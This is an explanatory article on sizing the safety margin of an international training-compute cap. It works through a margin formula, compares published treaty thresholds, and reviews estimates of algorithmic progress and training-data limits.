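# Sizing the safety margin of a training-compute cap when future algorithmic progress is uncertain

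## Why does a compute cap need a margin for algorithmic progress?

A compute cap is a proposed legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. During training, developers run data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The computation this takes, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap would ban any training run above a stated total and leave smaller runs alone or under lighter rules. One draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has such a ban as its main provision.

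The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* why it would limit compute even though the worry is what AI systems can do. Nobody can know a system's capabilities until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. But developers can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, and outsiders can verify the count by monitoring the chips. MIRI concedes that compute tracks capability only roughly.

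A compute cap needs a margin partly because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget, p is the performance of the resulting model and f is the state of the algorithms. Since f improves from year to year, the same b yields a higher p. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed for 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. A cap fixed at the same number of FLOP therefore allows more capable systems every year, whereas cheaper chips change only who can afford to train up to the cap.

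The argument for setting the cap some distance below the true danger point from the start is that lowering it late may do little good. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says governments must lower the cap once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. But a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, and states cannot easily prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. One permitted run above the true danger point could therefore defeat the agreement, even if governments lowered the cap afterwards.

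### The margin formula

The basic calculation needs four quantities. The danger level, D, is the training compute that the negotiators think is enough to build a dangerous system with the algorithms known when they set the cap. The progress rate, r, is algorithmic progress per year in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, r is log10(3), or about 0.48. The margin period, T, is the number of years the margin has to cover before anyone can change the cap. The margin, M, is how far the cap is below the danger level, in OOMs.

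After t years of steady progress, the dangerous system needs only D / 10^(r × t) FLOP. The cap has to stay at or below that amount for the whole margin period, and because the requirement keeps falling, the last day is the one that counts. Setting t equal to T gives

M = r × T

cap = D / 10^M

Suppose D is 10^26 FLOP, requirements fall threefold a year, and the cap has to last two years. The margin is 2 × log₁₀(3), or about 0.95 OOMs, which is a factor of nine. The cap is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

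| Years after the cap is set | Compute needed for the dangerous system (FLOP) | Position of a cap at 1.1 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | nine times below |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | three times below |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | level |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | three times too high |

The 10^26 in this example is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody knows the true danger level, and MIRI says so for both superintelligence and an AI that could automate AI research. The scaling laws that companies use for forecasting relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, and nobody has a dependable way to convert that error into real-world abilities. These laws also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, but how those will change is the uncertainty at issue here. Any error in D carries over in full to the cap. If the true figure were 10^25, the cap in the example would be too high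 on its first day, however well the negotiators had judged r. The margin M covers only progress, so uncertainty about D needs a separate allowance on top of it.

T is easy to underestimate because it starts when negotiators fix the number, not when the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagines one to two years between publishing its proposal and entry into force. At threefold progress a year, that delay alone uses up 0.5 to 0.95 OOMs, so the two-year margin in the example could be gone by the time the treaty takes effect. After that, T depends on how often the parties may revise the limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found quite different proposals for this. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote the draft treaty mentioned above, would have states review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions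 as often as every couple of months.

Progress can also come in jumps, which the formula doesn't account for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements 7.2-fold by itself. That is 0.86 OOMs, nearly the whole margin in the example. Some gains also require no extra training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that letting a finished model reason for longer when it answers can change its risk profile.

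### Catch-up and frontier progress

Researchers distinguish two rates where we have so far used a single rate, r, and the choice between them can change the margin a good deal.

Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Measuring it takes only release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates. In one comparison from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

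Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to observe, because measuring it requires estimating what older methods would have achieved at a scale where nobody tried them. Researchers usually train a family of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate. They often state the result in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* follows Epoch and defines this as the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without the innovation.

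Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pair of effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less investment over time, and the performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance over time. They measure investment in money, so both effects include cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. On their graph, the two effects are the same shift of one curve, read horizontally or vertically, so one might expect a single rate to describe both.

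In practice the speeds can differ, because followers catch up faster by learning from leaders. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, they know that the goal is attainable, and sometimes they know how the leader reached it. However, extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, so that a better algorithm there replaces a very large amount of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* leaves open how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

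Catch-up progress usually matters most for a cap. If one developer reached a dangerous capability using D FLOP before the cap came into force, the cap would have to stop everyone else from reproducing it below the limit. The catch-up rate determines how soon they could do so. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to reach the largest investors in compute first and many others later. A cap would also leave in place the conditions that make catch-up fast. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights, and the agreement they propose would let people keep using them. Those models could still serve as teachers for smaller ones.

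The rate of frontier progress matters when nobody has yet reached the dangerous capability. D is then a forecast, with no teacher model to copy and no proof that the capability is achievable. With compute held at the cap, any improvement in the best permitted system has to come from algorithms or data. Superintelligence, the main target of the MIRI agreement, is one such case. But the situation can change without warning, since a single violation or a secret state project would turn a capability that nobody has into one that others can try to match. Barnett also counts systems that substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous, and somebody may well build those long before superintelligence. A planner who is unsure which case applies should use the faster rate.

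### How published proposals set their limits

Existing proposals set very different thresholds. Those reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although many of these trigger audits or reserve development for an international laboratory rather than ban it outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates strict limits from regulatory ones. The strict limits it lists range from 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI agreement, through 10^25 in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, to 10^27 in both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), originally written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, recommends a global moratorium above 10^24 FLOP.

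| Proposal | Strict limit (FLOP) | Main reason for the number | Calculated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | below the expected danger level, with a buffer | no |
| Miotti | 10^24 | roughly the size of ChatGPT; human-level AI may be near | no |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | not in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison | not in the comparison |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | not in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison | not in the comparison |
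| Aguirre | 10^27 | larger than any system trained by March 2025 | no |

MIRI explains its choice of cap most fully. Its proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and forbid anyone to use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an older model. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they chose the 10^24 limit because it is below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and because it provides "some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress".

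MIRI argues that a limit that is too low would sacrifice a great deal of useful AI, but one that is too high could be disastrous. It compares choosing a limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and thinks current frontier models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since inspectors notice large facilities more readily than small ones, but MIRI gives this advantage little weight. The lower threshold of 10^22 is meant to be high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

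A margin could be calculated from two of the considerations, the rate at which compute requirements fall (about threefold a year, perhaps much faster on recent data) and the one to two years before entry into force. MIRI does not multiply them, and gives no value for the danger level D from which to subtract the result. If the formula had produced the 10^24 cap with r at 0.48 and T at two years, D would be 9 × 10^24. That is less than twice the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open model that MIRI does not regard as dangerous. MIRI places the danger level somewhere above the frontier models of the time, so most of the gap between D and 10^24 must be an allowance for not knowing D.

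The design also has a second buffer. Monitored runs may use only approved techniques, in practice those that existed before the agreement, and the agreement restricts research into new ones. Anyone with a forbidden new algorithm would have to use it below 10^22 FLOP or hide the run. MIRI describes two gambles: that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the old algorithms, and that 10^22 is too little even with illicit new ones. If the danger level were exactly 10^24, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would lower it to 10^22 in about four years. At sixtyfold a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, it would take a little over one year.

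Aguirre's 10^27 limit is above the training compute of every system that existed when he proposed it, and he calls it adjustable as people learn how capability scales with compute. He notes that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that a limit would not stay useful for long if the same held for the most capable systems, but he does not turn that rate into a margin. Miotti likewise leaves it to a future international body to update the threshold as techniques improve. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and over that period threefold yearly progress comes to 9.5 OOMs. No fixed limit could include a margin that large, so a plan with that horizon has to lower the limit repeatedly or slow the research itself.

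The strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a gap of three orders of magnitude. At threefold a year, that is more than six years of algorithmic progress, while MIRI allows for a delay of one or two years. Different views about r are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. It more probably reflects different guesses about D and different views on how cautious to be when D is unknown.

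## How fast have training algorithms been improving?

Central estimates of the progress rate r range from about 0.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year. Over a two-year margin period, the lowest estimate would put the cap less than three times below the danger level, and the highest would put it more than 3,000 times below. The estimates are based on different measurements, from the errors of small text predictors in the 2010s to the price of running recent chatbots, and only some of these capture something similar to progress under a cap.

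### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The usual baseline comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its data include 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

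They started from a scaling law that relates a model's prediction error L to its size N (the number of weights, or parameters) and the amount of training text S:

L = A / N^α + B / S^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To account for algorithmic progress, the researchers replaced N and S with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2022 model then behaves like a larger 2020 model trained on more text, and the fitted growth rates determine how much larger and how much more. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × S, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

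By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.80. People usually round the 2.7-fold figure to threefold.

The interval is too narrow because it assumes this one equation is right. The team tried about 90 versions. Pooling the ten that best predicted data held back from the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean 2.4 OOMs a year. Epoch AI has since used updated data to recalculate the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, or 0.18 to 1.81 OOMs, around the same central estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a 2024 study. Halving times of 14.3 and 4.5 months convert to 1.8 and 6.3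 times a year, so this is probably the original interval, not new evidence.

The baseline has deeper problems. Developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, since some innovations help mainly in large training runs. The equation also treats all developers as equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

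Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up, by comparing the rates before and after cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, and they warn that their data could easily miss a smaller change. The data also end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Rates from combined benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so no single one can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability on the same scale, so two AI models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version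 of these capability scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they used a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

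Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same training recipe. The team had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold a year (0.78 OOMs). Using the models with the highest b at each date instead gave about ninefold a year (0.95 OOMs), with estimates from 3 to 40 times (0.48 to 1.60 OOMs). The ninefold figure is more useful for setting a cap because a developer who has to stay below a compute limit will look for the most efficient recipe, while a model may set a capability record because it had a very large budget.

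The weak point is k. The rate for the most efficient models is fourfold a year using Llama 2, eightfold using the original Llama and thirtyfold using Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without the four Llama 3.1 models, the top of the range would be tenfold instead of fortyfold, so a planner who takes fortyfold (1.6 OOMs) as the pessimistic case is relying on a single model family.

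Other methods give equally wide ranges. According to Epoch AI's survey of the literature, an ordinary regression in the same study gave an estimate of twentyfold (7 to 40), and a direct comparison of similarly capable models gave tenfold (2 to 400). The survey also lists a 2025 estimate of threefold by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. Both the central figure and the interval are close to those of the recalculated baseline.

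### Catch-up rates since 2023

Aaron Scher took the direct approach much further in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope is the catch-up rate for that threshold.

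The slopes ranged from 0.32 orders of magnitude a year (twofold) to 4.48 (30,000-fold), with a median of 1.21 (sixteenfold). Scher's weighted mean, using weights he chose by judgement, was 1.76 (57-fold, which he rounds to 60).

The 60-fold figure depends heavily on the line for 45 points. That line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less compute. As Scher points out, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Dropping the 45-point line lowers the weighted mean from 1.76 to 1.39 OOMs, or from 57-fold to 25-fold. The median hardly moves, so it is safer to rely on.

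Errors in the compute estimates also tend to raise the measured rate of improvement. If a database entry understates a model's compute, the model looks like a new efficiency record and is used to estimate the trend. An overstated entry usually drops out because the model doesn't look like a record. An early version of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold, until Scher corrected wrong figures for a couple of models.

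Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, raised several objections in the comments. His first was that the results depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field think the developers of both used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching such a model with less compute is easy, and Shah thought it should be counted separately from catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

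Scher pointed to a leave-one-out test in which he had removed one record-setting model at a time, worked out which models would then have held the records, and fitted the line again. For eight of the nine thresholds with enough data, even the lowest slope was at least 0.89 OOMs a year (nearly eightfold). The exception was the 10-point threshold, where only three models set the trend and the slope ranged from 0.06 to 7.0. Scher also reran the analysis without the two models Shah had named. The weighted mean fell to 1.64 OOMs (44-fold) and the median stayed at 1.21. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought the drop in the mean was large for so few data points and said he preferred the median.

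Shah also thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. One version of the analysis gave rates between 1.15-fold and 19,400-fold depending on the threshold, and another, which included less certain compute estimates, gave rates in the billions. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved confidence, but said that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate he used to believe in. Shah accepted that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

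The remaining objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. These trends would make recent models look more efficient than they are. A leave-one-out test can't detect this bias because it affects recent models as a group.

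Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other people's work, is that training algorithms improve 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. That is 1.30 OOMs a year, with an interval of 0.30 to 2.30.

### A forecast and its outcome

Scher and Shah each made a testable forecast of the least compute that would be used to train any model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. The baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah forecast 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. He expected this target to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

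Nobody can settle the forecasts on their original terms, because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. Artificial Analysis gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B a score of 32 on version 4.1.1 (*Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*) but 19 on version 4.3 (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*), so a score of 65 no longer represents the same performance as it did in 2025. The company re-scored only the newest models for version 5, so Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart the AI race since 2023, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026.

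The Epoch index allows a rough check of Scher's and Shah's forecasts. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model a score of 144. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page gives the same score to a model that Alibaba released on 25 February 2026, five months after the DeepSeek model. Alibaba's model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so training it takes little compute for its size. By the 6 × N × S rule, it would have matched Scher's forecast if Alibaba had trained it on about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Shah's if on about 17 trillion.

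Alibaba probably used more than that. Scher estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model with the same number of active parameters, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which corresponds to about 43 trillion tokens. If the newer model took the same amount, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fell fivefold in five months, or 1.7 OOMs a year. If it took twice as much, the rate was 0.9 OOMs a year. Either way, the model would have missed both central forecasts, but it came out seven months before the deadline.

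This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it leaves out post-training and any larger model that may have served as a teacher. It is still evidence against a threefold annual rate. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen only to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP by February, and to use that much compute, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 135 trillion tokens, three times as many as its predecessor.

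Small models continued to catch up after that. In August 2026, Simon Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. But training a small model on enough text can still take a lot of compute, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

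### Prices and speed contests

Compute data are scarce, but progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) collected the prices of running language models from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark. It then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only models that had improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy. For frontier models, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year.

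Part of the fall in price comes from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so no seller can charge much above cost. With these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and adjusting for that leaves a 3.2-fold yearly fall (4.6 × 0.7), with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That is 0.51 OOMs a year, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.83. The result was almost the same on a set of competition mathematics problems.

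This figure measures inference, the computation needed to run a finished model, so it does not confirm the threefold rate for training. The paper cites a rule of thumb that inference compute grows with the number of parameters, which grows with the square root of training compute. If that rule held exactly, a 3.2-fold fall in inference compute would go with a tenfold fall in training compute. In practice, developers often train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run. This lowers the price without lowering training compute, so the true training rate could be well below tenfold.

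Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that coincidence explains the agreement between the threefold historical baseline, the threefold inference figure and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thinks inference prices have fallen mostly because of distillation, in which developers train small models on the outputs of large ones. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm total less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and a correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

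As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests that the gain splits into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from making better use of the chips and 8× from better data. A compute cap limits operations rather than dollars, so only the gains from learning algorithms and data matter for it. Together they give a 40× gain over seven years, or 0.23 OOMs a year. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is no expert, so the split is best taken as a rough guess.

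Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the price study, found a similar figure using better-documented results in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). The paper analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight chips. Every record-setting run comes with its code and training curves. Almost all the time saved during the contest came from using fewer operations. From 2019 to 2026, efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year (0.21 OOMs) with model size and data held fixed, and about 2.2-fold a year (0.34 OOMs) with a rough allowance for better data and better use of it.

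These are probably the cleanest measurements available, but they cover very little of what goes into a modern model. The contest model is tiny, has no post-training and does not learn from a teacher model. Some of the winning tricks work only at that size, so the measured rate would be too high for larger models. The contest also misses any innovation that helps only large models.

### Estimates from 2026

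The most useful recent estimate is by Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 baseline and the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he put progress, including post-training, at around tenfold a year (1.0 OOM), with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold (0.30 to 1.70 OOMs). He describes this as a best guess that might change from day to day. He thinks progress is several-fold a year partly because gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, from 2020, even though the two took about the same amount of training compute. That difference implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

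Later evidence from 2026 is indirect. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, faster than the five- to tenfold in the 2025 price study. The rate of price decline can't be used as r without adjusting for hardware and competition. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found no clear change of slope in the records for the NanoGPT contest or a similar one in image recognition, even though AI systems now contribute to both. But public contests may not reflect progress inside companies, and METR calculated in November that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had been falling much faster since early 2026.

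| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | OOMs per year | Interval in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 0.25–0.80 (95%) |
| The same, recalculated by Epoch AI | pretraining | 3× | 0.48 | 0.18–1.81 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | mostly pretraining | 6× | 0.78 | 0–1.70 (range) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | mostly pretraining | 9× | 0.95 | 0.48–1.60 (range) |
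| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | mostly pretraining | 3× | 0.48 | 0.30–1.60 (95%) |
| Scher, median | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.21 | none given |
| Scher, weighted mean | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 1.76 | none given |
| Scher, overall view | catch-up | 20× | 1.30 | 0.30–2.30 (80%) |
| Shah, forecast | catch-up, one model | 13× | 1.10 | 0.58–1.80 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | inference, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 0.51 | 0.19–0.83 (90%) |
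| Gundlach, fixed data | tiny models, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 0.21 | none given |
| Gundlach, with better data | tiny models, 2019–2026 | 2.2× | 0.34 | none given |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | all training | 10× | 1.00 | 0.30–1.70 (80%) |

Ho, Scher and Shah disagreed about method, but their best guesses all fall between 1.0 and 1.3 OOMs a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates and Ho and Shah wrote a paper together. It still suggests that the old figure of 0.48 is too low as a central estimate for recent catch-up progress.

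### Why the estimates differ

The largest identifiable difference between the 2024 baseline and newer estimates is post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. The baseline leaves it out entirely. Newer estimates capture some of its benefits, since their benchmark scores come from finished models, but they mostly leave out its compute because few developers publish the figure. Scher thinks post-training compute was below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models in his data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, and Ho and his colleague Arden Berg put the gain at roughly tenfold. A single tenfold jump, which may not happen again, adds 0.4 OOMs a year when spread over the two and a half years in Scher's data. That would account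 for much of the gap between the baseline and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.0.

Distillation raises the measured rate of progress because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model, not the large one that taught it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. *Rosetta Stone* excluded distilled models where they could be identified. Scher kept them, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones. His choice is right for a cap, so long as strong teachers remain available, because inspectors would count the FLOP of the new run but not those of an older model trained legally years before.

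Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting and ignored the cost of the extra thinking, whereas the price study included the cost of every token. This is one reason the price study's rate is lower. Scher replies that running costs are too small to stop a dangerous user, and cites a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 for each success. A cap on training compute doesn't limit thinking time, so here too the more generous method, which ignores the cost of thinking, suits a cap better.

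The choice of benchmark, by contrast, inflates the estimate. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and almost nobody trained models for such tasks in 2023. Older models therefore score badly on it, and part of the apparent gain in efficiency reflects a change in what developers trained for. Ho lowers his estimate slightly to account for this. How much this matters for a cap depends on which dangerous skill is at issue. Developers already train hard for programming, which is close to hacking and to AI research, but probably much less for other dangerous skills.

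Progress also seems to be faster for more capable models. In the price study, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason. The most capable systems matter most for a cap, so an average over all levels probably understates the relevant rate, although the figures for the top levels come from few models and short periods.

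## Could data limits or restricted experiments slow progress under a cap?

The rates in the previous section all come from years when developers could train models as large as they could afford and test new methods at any size. A cap would change that, so r could be different under one. Progress could slow for two reasons. Developers might run short of text to train on, and they might be unable to test ideas at scale. If either slows progress, a cap needs a smaller margin than past rates suggest.

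### The supply of text

The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*. In a later revision, they estimate that the web pages search engines index contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assume that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, but that developers can get up to five times as much use from it by training on it repeatedly. This gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single run would use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50,000 times the limit in the MIRI agreement.

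A capped run needs far less text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and a fixed budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gives

tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

A compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 FLOP has 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 trillion tokens. Developers often use more text than this, which is called overtraining. Frontier models may be overtrained by a factor of up to 100, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). A factor of 100 means 2,000 tokens per parameter, and ten times as much text for the same compute.

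| Cap (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Share of effective stock | Tokens needed at 2,000 per parameter | Share of effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.18 trillion | 0.05% | 1.8 trillion | 0.5% |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 0.5% | 18 trillion | 5% |
| 10^25 | 5.8 trillion | 1.4% | 58 trillion | 14% |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 14% | 580 trillion | 144% |

Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, even an extremely overtrained model would need only a little more text than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Developers would run short of text only if they heavily overtrained models under the loosest proposed caps. The post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts slower progress once developers run out of data between 2028 and 2031, but those dates depend on training runs continuing to grow.

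Data can also fall short in quality or in coverage, meaning whether the data show a skill at all. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes both from quantity in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). For example, there is plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less data that shows good judgement about which research to pursue. A cap doesn't fill these gaps, so they could still delay some dangerous capabilities.

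### Getting more from limited text

Researchers have found several ways to cope with a shortage of training text. Earlier experiments, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that models could train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss compared with fresh text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained on 200 million tokens, used a penalty on large weights that was 30 times stronger than usual, and combined several models into an ensemble. Their best recipe needed 5.17 times less data than their baseline.

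These methods save text by using more compute, which is a bad trade under a low cap, where developers have more text than they can use and too little compute. The ensembles could still create a loophole if inspectors count each member as a separate run, because a developer could train several models just below the cap and combine them. Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble into a single model an eighth of the size and kept 83% of the benefit.

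Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, is more relevant. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had small models rewrite each document in new words or another format, such as a question and answer. They then trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters with a tenth of the human text such models would normally need. Adding the rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repeating the originals. For the two larger models, adding rewritten text also beat training on the same amount of fresh human text. If this holds at larger sizes, rewriting would also help developers who have plenty of text, because it makes each token more useful. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes rephrasing by small models as a practical way to produce training data on the scale that large models need.

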